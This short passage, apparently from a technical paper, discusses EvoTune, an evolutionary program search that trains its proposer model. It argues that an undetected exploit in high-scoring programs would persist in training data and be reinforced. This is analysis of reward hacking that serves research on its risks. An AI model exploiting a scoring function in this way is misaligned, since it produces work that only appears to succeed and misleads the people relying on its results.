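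Training the proposer would make an undetected exploit harder to remove. In a search with fixed weights, the exploit spreads only through later prompts, and a new search starts without it. EvoTune's training data includes high-scoring programs from every earlier phase, so the exploit would stay in the data and the model would learn to write it more often.
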